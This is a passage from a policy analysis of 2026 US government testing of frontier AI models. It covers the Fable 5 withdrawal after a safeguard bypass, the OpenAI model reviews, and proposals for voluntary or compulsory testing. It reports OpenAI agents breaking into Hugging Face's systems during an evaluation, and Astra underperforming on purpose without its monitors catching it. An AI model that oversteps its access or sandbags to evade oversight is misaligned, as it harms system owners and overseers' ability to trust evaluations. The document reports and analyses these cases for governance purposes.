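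Anthropic argued that the Amazon report showed very little. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that all eight of the other models it asked to reproduce the exploit demonstration succeeded, including the small and comparatively weak Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the bypass gave attackers no added capability. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself while its main product was unavailable, and it tested only what Amazon had found, so the results do not rule out that someone could have taken the method further.

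The company nevertheless trained a new classifier with the government's help. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, a drawback for paying customers. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after this change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong".

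CAISI's researchers thought the original safeguards were very strong, so the extra classifier probably wasn't the only reason officials changed their minds. At about the time the controls ended, Anthropic also promised to give government partners earlier access to models that "materially advance" the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It said it would lend staff to work beside government testers, set aside computing power for them, and report serious jailbreaks to officials quickly. The government may have wanted the classifier, the promises or more time to protect its own systems.

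The government first approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on June 26, then lifted the export controls on June 30. Fable 5 was back online on July 1. It had been unavailable for 19 days, which Bove (2026) rounds down to two weeks in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The dispute also showed that nobody had an agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting one that scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

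- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily someone could discover it

Amazon's finding would score low on the first of these if Anthropic's comparison is right. An official using the scale could still disagree about the evidence, but would have to say which score was wrong.

Most of what the public knows about the government's reasoning comes from Anthropic and unnamed officials. The public does not know whether CAISI or any other agency had noticed the weakness before June 9. The Pentagon and Anthropic were also already fighting over limits on military use of Claude, which, as Transformer noted, made it difficult to separate a safety concern from hostility to the company. It is clearer that the withdrawal followed a private company's report, made three days after release, rather than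 a failed government test. The report prompted officials to use a law they could have invoked without any testing.

### GPT-5.6, June 26 to July 9

OpenAI's next release went differently, partly because the company cooperated before launch. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to the White House since before the Anthropic directive, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Two White House offices, one led by the National Cyber Director and the other by the president's science adviser, then asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. That would be incorrect if officials had already asked Anthropic to hold back Fable 5, in which case OpenAI was only the first company known to have agreed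 to such a request.

The source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's results partly support that description. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of developing exploits while writing about a third as much text. In trials on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below "Critical", the top level in the Preparedness Framework, its policy on which abilities require which safeguards. OpenAI thought its safeguards were adequate for broader access, but the government was asking for restrictions.

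The limited preview began on June 26. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, put the number of partners at 20. Accounts of who chose them differ in emphasis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo to employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI's public announcement said only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a process in which OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback. In a post on X quoted by teiss, Altman wrote that extensive safety tests were "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

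OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attacks against its safeguards to find universal jailbreaks, and it planned two more weeks of attacks by human experts. CAISI did the government's testing. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions while the work continued. Commerce Secretary Lutnick reportedly wanted assurance that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, though there was no published list of the relevant parts.

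On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", and late that night OpenAI announced a July 9 launch. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on July 8, also quotes a White House official's denial that "no such permission is required or granted". The official said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. But OpenAI itself had spoken of a green light. The official may well have been right legally, but OpenAI had postponed an open launch at the government's request and then waited for an answer. Critics, including the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, regard this as licensing in practice.

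The public release came 13 days after the preview for partners. Executive Order 14409 sets no limit on the time between those two releases, so a developer that planned its launch around the advertised 30 days could still be waiting after they had passed. Government staff had seen the model before June 26, so the total review took longer than 13 days, but its starting date is not public.

Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the administration, but he didn't name any. *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reports that Altman supported government testing as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick". The review's value is hard to judge without details of the changes, which could have closed a dangerous gap in the safeguards or concerned customer lists and paperwork. CAISI's results would help settle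 this, as would a list of the changes with the findings that led to them.

### GPT-6 Astra, August 7 to September 3

OpenAI itself slowed its next major release, a model called Astra. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and said it would ask government agencies to test the model. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

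OpenAI was also cautious because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an earlier cyber evaluation. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI suspended some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, to secure its own computers. It therefore worried about what Astra might do unprompted, including before release, as well as what malicious users might do with it.

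By September 1 OpenAI had decided that Astra reached the Critical level. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, though it may have seen some of them in training. OpenAI then built a newer test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and, in the process, found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

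Experts also directed Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. It built an attack that started when the browser opened a file, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. Ten weeks earlier, Sol had found pieces of a browser attack but could not put them together unaided. The tests were not identical, but the results suggest a large gain between reviews.

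OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In the company's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The real improvement may be smaller, because the tests used a fixed set of attack prompts that, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), was "designed to jailbreak earlier models". The company also added monitors that could stop unauthorised actions, and it initially restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. The system card also reports that when OpenAI pushed Astra to perform below its real ability on a test, the model could do so without the company's monitors catching it, a finding that matters to government testers too.

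Much less is public about the government's role. On September 2, the day before the release, Altman confirmed in an interview that the administration had reviewed Astra, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*. He called the review a "productive process" and said it was voluntary, "but we of course did it". Neither he nor the company has said when officials gained access, which agencies tested the model or whether they asked for changes. It is also unknown whether the NSA's director designated Astra a covered frontier model, though it seems an obvious candidate because OpenAI rated it Critical for hacking.

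The release came 27 days after OpenAI's first warning. That is close enough to 30 to suggest that the government had its full period, but the dates alone don't prove it. OpenAI needed much of August for its own evaluations and repairs, and might not have launched any earlier without a government review. Astra therefore provides little evidence of how long the new framework delays a release.

OpenAI also staggered Astra's release. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the company started with businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities. This resembles the order's idea of giving trusted partners early access. However, OpenAI presented the limits as its own policy, and it is not publicly known whether officials helped choose the first users, as they had for GPT-5.6.

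### The Accord and its December deadlines

On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI in general), a set of voluntary commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The commitments cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

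On October 4, Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a task force on AI. On December 3, its leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the Accord's goals, though a company faces no penalty for missing one. By December 31, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

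Neither the Accord's reported terms nor the new deadlines include government testing before release. An outside auditor might examine an unreleased model, but the company would be its client, and the auditor might not have the NSA's secret information or CAISI's access to other agencies' specialists. Auditors could still help government testers, for instance by checking whether a company had installed the safeguards it described. No reported term requires auditors to share their findings with CAISI.

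The two arrangements cover different sets of companies. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the Accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it, though neither was among the five developers with CAISI agreements in May. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. If they became binding, companies would have to hire auditors and answer to their boards but would have no new duty to show the government a model before its release.

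## The case for voluntary testing that only advises

Under the American system as written, a developer may decline a test, and a bad result can't stop a release. Many critics see this as a gap that Congress should fill. The system also has serious defenders, who expect that a government with the power to block releases would use it badly and think testers can do most of their useful work without that power.

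### Who defends it

At the start of Executive Order 14409, the administration says that America leads in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and that the government should secure the country's computer systems by working with companies. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave a more practical defence on the day Trump signed the order. He argued that cutting the review from 90 days to 30 would let developers comply without delaying their releases, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

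*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), published a month before the order, made the fullest argument. It proposed that developers voluntarily give CAISI any model with "materially new capabilities" two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found that the model would expose hospitals, local governments or power companies to attack, it would tell CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. If CISA's director then decided that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently, the agency could draw on an existing federal fund to help those organisations find weaknesses and protect their networks. The developer could still release the model on schedule.

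Advisory testing is useful even if nobody can stop the release, because it can warn defenders. These warnings help most with cyberattacks. Three weeks gives a hospital a little time to repair its software, but no similar fix can protect a city against a new pathogen. For biological risks, advice is mainly useful for helping the developer improve its safeguards.

Dean Ball, the first of the two authors, worked on AI policy in the Trump White House. He opposes government approval of models but supports regulating developers in other ways. In *What Should Be Done*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation on June 26, 2026, he attacks the new review as "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, he proposes a federal law requiring developers to publish safety plans, with private auditors checking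 whether they follow them. The government would certify the auditors instead of reviewing models, though security agencies could still run their own tests.

Ball had held a similar view for at least a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large developers, not particular models. Ball therefore supports binding duties on companies but voluntary government tests of their products. He was about to join OpenAI when he wrote the June essay, though he said the views were his own.

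### Whether developers share more with testers who can't punish them

A developer that reveals a weakness to an agency with a veto may give it a reason to block the release, so it is safer for the developer to share only what the rules require. If the agency can only advise, the developer loses little by being frank and may get help fixing the weakness. The tests of 2025 fit this account, since OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers far more than any law required. Ball and Frazier extend the point to leaks, warning that companies will stop cooperating unless CISA guards information about models as carefully as it guards reports from private security researchers.

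However, nobody has compared what developers share voluntarily with what the same developers would share under compulsion, and the events of June 2026 suggest that pressure can also produce access. Anthropic promised officials earlier access and more help with testing around the end of the export controls. Compulsion probably does less to make companies candid. A company can deliver a model on time without mentioning the filter its engineers are worried about, and a tester with a few weeks may never find it.

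The argument also assumes that a tester's findings won't reach someone who can punish the company. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June directive against Anthropic, so a developer that confides in CAISI is confiding in part of a department that can take its product off the market. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Testers who only advise need developers to trust them and the public to believe them, and both become harder if their advice passes through political staff.

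### Whether officials are fit to decide

A test can show that a model breaks into a simulated company network. But the decision whether to release the model also depends on how well its safeguards work, how much defenders would gain from it, and whether attackers can already get something similar elsewhere. Ball complained in June that the administration itself didn't know what standards would satisfy it.

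He had some grounds for this. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Ball as saying that CAISI was under a stop-work order for most of the dispute over Fable 5, so the government had sidelined the office best able to assess the model. SmarterX reports his observation that a new head of CAISI lost the job within days. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described more departures from the White House and a quarrel between the Treasury Secretary and the National Cyber Director over who should handle AI.

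A government that can't judge whether a model should be released may not give very good advice either. Defenders of advisory testing can answer that bad advice does less damage than a bad veto, because a developer can ignore a false alarm. But if testers overlook a dangerous ability, the developer can release the model under either system, and the government test may make people more confident that it is safe.

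Official incompetence doesn't make the developer a good judge either, because although the company knows its model better than anyone, it earns money by releasing it. Some developers say so themselves. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* quotes an OpenAI executive on release decisions: "We don't think any specific lab should be making that decision unilaterally." Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, as Transformer noted during the Fable dispute.

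The shortage of skill could also be temporary. UK AISI has shown that a government can build a team that finds weaknesses developers missed. Paul Roetzer, SmarterX's founder, doubts that many other governments will do the same. By his generous estimate, the United States has about 500 top AI researchers, and he expects none of them to leave a lab for government. His doubt applies equally to Ball's private auditors, who would have to come from the same small group.

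### Whether delay helps the wrong people

Ball's economic argument is that a developer earns back the cost of training a frontier model in its first few months of broad availability, so each week of delay uses up some of the most valuable time. He also warned that limiting access to about 100 approved companies could never pay for data centres costing $100 billion, and that the government's approach would "break the AI industry within three to six months". The government lifted the restrictions within weeks, so his forecast was never tested.

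RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that restrictions on American models could help Chinese developers catch up and win customers abroad who no longer trust American companies to keep a service running. Chinese developers have no part in the voluntary framework, which Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". But losing customers seems the more immediate danger. The leading open-weight models were still months behind the best hosted ones in cyber ability, so a single delay of two or three weeks wouldn't close the gap. Foreign customers can lose confidence much faster, and a ban on all foreign users, imposed on a Friday afternoon, gave them reason to.

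Whether delay hurts defenders depends on who has to wait. A bank's software stays vulnerable for longer if its security team has to wait for the model, but the bank gets a head start over criminals if the team can use it before the public. Project Glasswing and the order's use of trusted partners are both meant to provide that head start. An approval system could likewise avoid harming defenders by giving them early access, though smaller organisations outside the chosen group would still wait with everyone else.

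A voluntary review can also cause delay. Sacks said 30 days would fit into a developer's normal schedule. But later that month, before the voluntary framework existed, OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6's open launch at the government's request.

### Favouritism and entrenchment

An old fear about licensing is that officials will use it to demand things unrelated to the licence's purpose. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, explains how this could happen with AI. A developer can't earn anything from its model while waiting for approval, so it has a strong reason to agree to conditions. The first condition might be to show that the model won't help users build cyberweapons, but a later administration could ask the company to explain why the model disagrees with federal policy.

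Loesel's example is China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022. In 2023 it extended the requirement to public AI services and added security assessments. Regulators then withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology as well as its safety, which turned registration into licensing. The example shows how a small procedure can grow, though China had no independent courts or opposition party to resist the change.

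A Supreme Court decision has made it harder to design an agency that avoids this danger. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 in the summer of 2026, the court held that the president may dismiss the heads of most regulatory agencies at will. Ben Rossen, whom thezvi quotes, pointed out that Congress could therefore create a commission with power over frontier models but couldn't protect its leaders from removal. Any American body with a veto over releases would probably answer to whoever was president.

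These are strong arguments against giving officials wide discretion, but they don't show that voluntary systems are free of it. Just Security's article argues that the order could entrench large companies *because* it is voluntary. The agencies write the framework only "with AI developers", and officials and developers together pick the trusted partners without published criteria. The leading companies can use the state's authority while deciding who gets the best models first. Smaller competitors have to cultivate officials or go without early access. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical political example, in which an administration secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart.

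Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes licensing but has reached a similar conclusion. In the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), he praised CAISI as an "early alert system" that made licences unnecessary. But after the Fable dispute, he argued in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that the informal system might be worse than a formal one like the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA), which must approve new drugs before companies sell them. An agency working under a statute has to give public reasons and allow appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private over an accusation it could not properly contest.

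So the best protection against favouritism may be published criteria and a right of appeal, which either system could have. A truly advisory test needs them less, because a favoured company has less to gain. But choosing trusted partners is a real power, and the order sets almost no rules for it.

### Whether voluntary terms keep up

A law written around today's models can soon be out of date. Biden's reporting rule relied mainly on the amount of computing used in training, and developers have since found ways to reach the same ability with much less. Voluntary agreements are easier to revise. The government renegotiated its 2024 terms with Anthropic and OpenAI without going to Congress, and the June order allowed only 60 days for a new framework. Ball has a broader concern about making rules early. He told 80,000 Hours that we could "lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic".

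Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* supports part of this case. It examines approval regulation, which requires a minimum set of experiments and a government licence that depends at least partly on the results, and gives several reasons to think that a simple version would fit frontier AI badly.

The same flexibility makes promises unreliable, because officials can improve or worsen the terms within a week. In 2026 they did much of their revising out of public view. Ball himself favours a middle course, in which political institutions decide how much risk is acceptable and a technical body keeps the tests up to date. Google's *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) proposes something close to the technical half of this, an industry-backed organisation under federal oversight that would set standards and verify voluntary audits. Speed is therefore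 a good reason to keep technical details out of statutes, but a weaker reason to have no statute.

### "Voluntary in name only"

The main objection to this case is that no developer could safely refuse testing after June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. The Center for American Progress calls the controls an "implicit threat" to every later frontier model and notes that OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks afterwards. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release, but Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) concluded that developers now "need to keep the government happy". In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still described a de facto licensing system.

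Defenders can reply that the fault lies in the use of export controls, a power the Commerce Department would still have without CAISI. Ball therefore did not contradict himself when he supported voluntary testing in May and then, as Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports, called the directive "simply cartoonish" in June.

The reply works as a defence of voluntary testing in principle, but it is a weaker defence of the current American system. Whether a test is voluntary depends on what the government can do to a company that refuses, including under laws unrelated to testing. Ball and Frazier had looked for laws that might let the president compel vetting and found none that fitted well. They did not list export controls, which the government used five weeks later to get much the same result.

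Anthropic hadn't refused the tests, so its case differs slightly from the problem critics usually describe. Londoño, for example, writes that companies refusing the tests will probably face retaliation. Government testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but Anthropic reportedly declined a request to pause the release. The promise broken most clearly in June was therefore that the government's view was only advice. A developer could reasonably conclude that submitting to tests offers little protection if it then ignores what officials want.

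Officials could fix some of this by saying publicly when they would use export controls against a model and by barring the use of confidential test results for that purpose, except in an emergency. A later president could cancel such a policy, so making it last would require an act of Congress. Londoño, who wants less regulation than almost anyone else in this debate, also calls for legislation.

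### What a developer gains, and what happens if it stays out

A developer that takes part gets some protection from blame as well as expert help. Ball and Frazier imagine a company releasing a powerful hacking model days before an election. The losing side could claim that someone had used it to tamper with the vote, and the company could rebut that claim more easily if the government had tested the model and warned election offices. Taking part also gives a developer some influence over the rules and may help keep Congress from imposing stricter ones.

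But participation exposes the developer's most valuable product to people outside the company. The law firm Ropes & Gray advised clients in June to examine the intellectual property terms before joining, since the order left the details to negotiation. It also warned that foreign developers might have trouble at home if they submitted models to the NSA, an American spy agency. The government doesn't promise to leave the model alone afterwards, though a developer might value that promise more than anything the government does offer.

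Ropes & Gray expects companies that stay out of voluntary testing to face informal pressure and damage to their reputations, because a voluntary practice that most of an industry follows tends to become the standard for judging every company in it. There is no public example of a developer with a CAISI agreement refusing a test, so it is unknown how severely the American government would respond.

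Britain has a voluntary testing system that only advises. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, the government announced no penalty. A voluntary system should treat a refusal this way, but the refusal left Britain with no test results of its own for a major model on the day it came out.

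## The case for compulsory testing, with or without a power to block

Anthropic broke no law when it kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, because Britain doesn't require developers to submit their models. Supporters of compulsory testing want to take that choice away. Their main proposals concern the United States and differ on what should happen after a bad result. OpenAI would make the developer publish the government's findings but still let it release the model. Anthropic and Third Way, a centre-left think tank in Washington, would let the government block or reverse the release.

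### A deadline and no veto

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* on June 2, 2026, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The company argues that voluntary commitments are no longer enough and that Congress should require CAISI to evaluate "the most capable frontier models" before public release. OpenAI wants the requirement to cover few models but would leave it to lawmakers to define which ones.

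CAISI would examine what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains in the finished product. It would then recommend ways to reduce that risk. The developer could reject the advice, but it would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain its response. The public could then learn that a company had released a model against official advice, which is hard now because most of CAISI's results stay private.

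Congress would also set a deadline for the evaluation, though OpenAI doesn't suggest a number of days. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or other resources, the developer could release the model without penalty. The law would set thresholds for retesting updated versions, so that a developer didn't have to wait for CAISI after every small change.

Before evaluation becomes compulsory, OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it, speed up its hiring and give it access to classified computers. The duty would begin once the center "has sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". OpenAI doesn't say who would decide that CAISI was ready, so Congress could delay the duty indefinitely by underfunding the center.

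A separate proposal would put commercial pressure on developers. Federal agencies would ban frontier systems from government devices unless they had undergone a recognised safety evaluation, and would stop buying products that rely on unevaluated models for sensitive work. A developer that released a model after CAISI missed a deadline might therefore reach the public but lose government customers until CAISI finished its evaluation.

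In a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objects that this requirement binds developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allows. If several powerful models arrived together and CAISI fell behind, each developer would get automatic permission to release just when the government knew least. Khan suggests that a missed deadline could instead trigger a short extension, which would keep some pressure on CAISI to finish without rewarding the developer for CAISI's delay.

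The blueprint also leaves open when the testing period starts. A developer could hand over a model on time, take two weeks to set up working access, and still release the model when the period ended. Congress could prevent this by starting the period only when CAISI confirmed that it had everything it needed.

Even an evaluation that finished on time couldn't stop a release. Khan calls the arrangement "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement" (a red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses). A developer that ignored the findings would face bad publicity and, if the model later caused severe harm, possible lawsuits. Khan considers this workable for most of what the blueprint covers but weak for the worst dangers, since a lawsuit could not undo a biological attack.

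Publicity might have more force than that suggests. A bank would have trouble explaining to its regulator why it had bought a model that CAISI had warned about. But the warning wouldn't deter criminals, and it might lead some of them to choose that model.

Khan recognises that leaving out the veto has a real benefit, since no single official stands between a company and the public. Khan's more practical worry is timing. OpenAI wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, including California's SB 53, which is already in force. Congress could cancel those laws in a day, whereas CAISI might need years to develop the tests meant to replace them.

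### Power to stop or reverse a release

Eight days after OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic published a stricter one that asked for the government to have legal power to block models. Two days later, the Commerce Department improvised such a power by using export controls to force its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models off the market.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation. Developers would have to submit to technical testing and auditing, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fell short of high safety standards. The testing would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control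 of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers.

Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make good rules. For that reason, Anthropic asked only for transparency in 2023 and 2024, when it was unclear what form the risks would take. He now writes that "the risks are clearly here", citing Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, but that biological risks "may soon follow" and serious risks from AI acting on its own may not be far behind. By his account, the case for moving from disclosure to binding rules is therefore much stronger for cyberattacks than for the other dangers.

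The same difference weakens the comparison with aviation. Aircraft inspectors rely on decades of accident investigations and fairly settled engineering standards. AI testers can watch a model break into a test network, but they have no accepted way to measure loss of control, as Khan points out. A body modelled on the FAA would have to write some of its safety standards while applying them.

The details are in the company's Advanced AI Framework, in which Anthropic (2026) proposes duties for a developer that meets two conditions. The developer must build models using more than 10^25 computing operations in training, and it must either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It would have to:

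- test its models for the four dangers and publish a summary of the results
- publish a report on its overall risk at least every six months
- hire an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment

The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusions.

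In Amodei's comparison, airlines can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it. Anthropic's framework doesn't clearly require the independent evaluator to finish before each release. A developer would publish its own test results when it released a significantly more capable model, while the evaluator would work to a regular schedule. The main penalties are fines and a ban on releasing *further* models until the developer corrects the problem. In extreme cases, the government could also restrict a model already in use. A dangerous model could therefore reach the public before any of these penalties or restrictions applied, though its developer would have a strong reason to avoid that.

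A government agency would decide who was covered and could set standards for evaluators or license them. It could act if the developer hadn't published the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if a risk assessment found "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite the safeguards. The developer could write that assessment itself, which gives it some reason to understate the risks. Anthropic tries to prevent this with penalties for misleading statements and with the outside review.

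Anthropic lists several ways to limit the agency's power and lets lawmakers combine them:

- The agency could have to sue the developer and persuade a court to impose the penalty.
- It could act only on the listed violations, never on its own opinion of the risk.
- It could have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could challenge its decisions through fast court review.

For an imminent catastrophe, the agency might act first, but its restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

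In the Third Way memo *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) calls for something closer to Amodei's aviation model. Before every launch of a new frontier model, independent evaluators would have to decide whether it was safe to release, and the developer could not release it if they decided it wasn't. Evaluators would consult agencies with classified information, defenders of critical infrastructure would get approved models first, and decisions would be temporary and reversible where possible. Sexton doesn't set a deadline for the evaluation or describe an appeal process.

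The table compares the two companies' proposals with the voluntary system.

| | Voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409 | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to submit | None | Yes, for the most capable models once CAISI is ready | Yes, large developers must regularly hire an independent evaluator |
| Time limit | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | A deadline set by Congress, after which the developer may release | No waiting period before release. Risk reports are due at least every six months |
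| Power to block | None in the order | None | Yes, through fines, bans on further models and, in extreme cases, limits on released ones |
| Tester | Government agencies | CAISI, with certified private assessors for periodic reviews | Private evaluators at first, perhaps a government agency later |
| Treatment of updates | No published rule | Congress sets thresholds for testing again | New published results if a model is materially more capable or has materially weaker safeguards |
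| Appeal | None | No way to dispute CAISI's findings, but the developer can release anyway | Fast court review, or a rule that the agency must sue first |

### Government testers or private ones

If the agency may act only on an evaluator's findings, the evaluator has much of the power to decide whether a model is dangerous. Both companies would give private organisations a role. OpenAI wants CAISI to certify assessors who would periodically examine a developer's security, internal use of its own models and progress in using AI to build better AI. Amodei would accept either a government tester or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects.

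Using private evaluators could spare a government from building a large staff, and Sexton thinks it might also protect decisions from White House interference. But private evaluators would find it harder to use classified information, and they could approve models too readily because the developers they examine would pay them. Anthropic recognises that companies might shop for the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, perhaps paying them from a common industry fund. An evaluator's next contract would then no longer depend directly on whether a developer was satisfied.

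Khan questions whether the United States needs a private testing industry. The government uses outside assessors to check the security of cloud computing services because there are too many services for officials to check themselves, but there are only about five frontier developers. CAISI could probably start testing their models sooner than a new industry could, and it would be easier to keep independent. Khan accepts that the number of model versions could grow enough to justify using both CAISI and private testers.

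Access to secret information gives government testers a clear advantage on cyber and biological weapons. Private evaluators seem better suited to checking whether a company follows its own procedures, which takes time but seldom requires a security clearance.

### What the House bills would require

The main bills in the House of Representatives rely on independent verification organisations, private companies that the government would license to check developers' safety work. On June 4, 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which ran to nearly 300 pages, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) includes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July they introduced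 a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which also uses verification organisations.

Neither version requires a government test before release. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times Anthropic's threshold. Developers would have to publish their own assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new or substantially modified model. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing, more of those models could fall outside the bill.

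Only a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, would have to hire a licensed verifier. In a statement, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte defends tying duties to spending as a way to spare smaller companies. The verifier would assess the developer's safety work and report to the company and the government at least every six months. It would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass with a level of risk that would fail a less useful one. The verifier would have to put a value on those benefits, which is as much a political judgement as a technical one.

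The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the department licensed the first available verifier, developers would have up to a year to hire one, so the checks might not start until 18 months or more after the bill became law.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model even during development. Unless the Secretary said otherwise, the order would also cover retrained copies and later models trained largely on the original's output. This should stop a developer from avoiding a ban by releasing a slightly altered version.

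Sexton criticises both bills because they "never require anyone" to decide before release whether to block a model. That is accurate, though a verifier that happened to find a danger in time could warn of it before release. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, makes a related complaint about who would run the system. The bill creates the Under Secretary's post but provides no budget for the office beyond registration fees, which may cover only the cost of registration. The bill also doesn't mention CAISI, which already tests frontier models within the same department.

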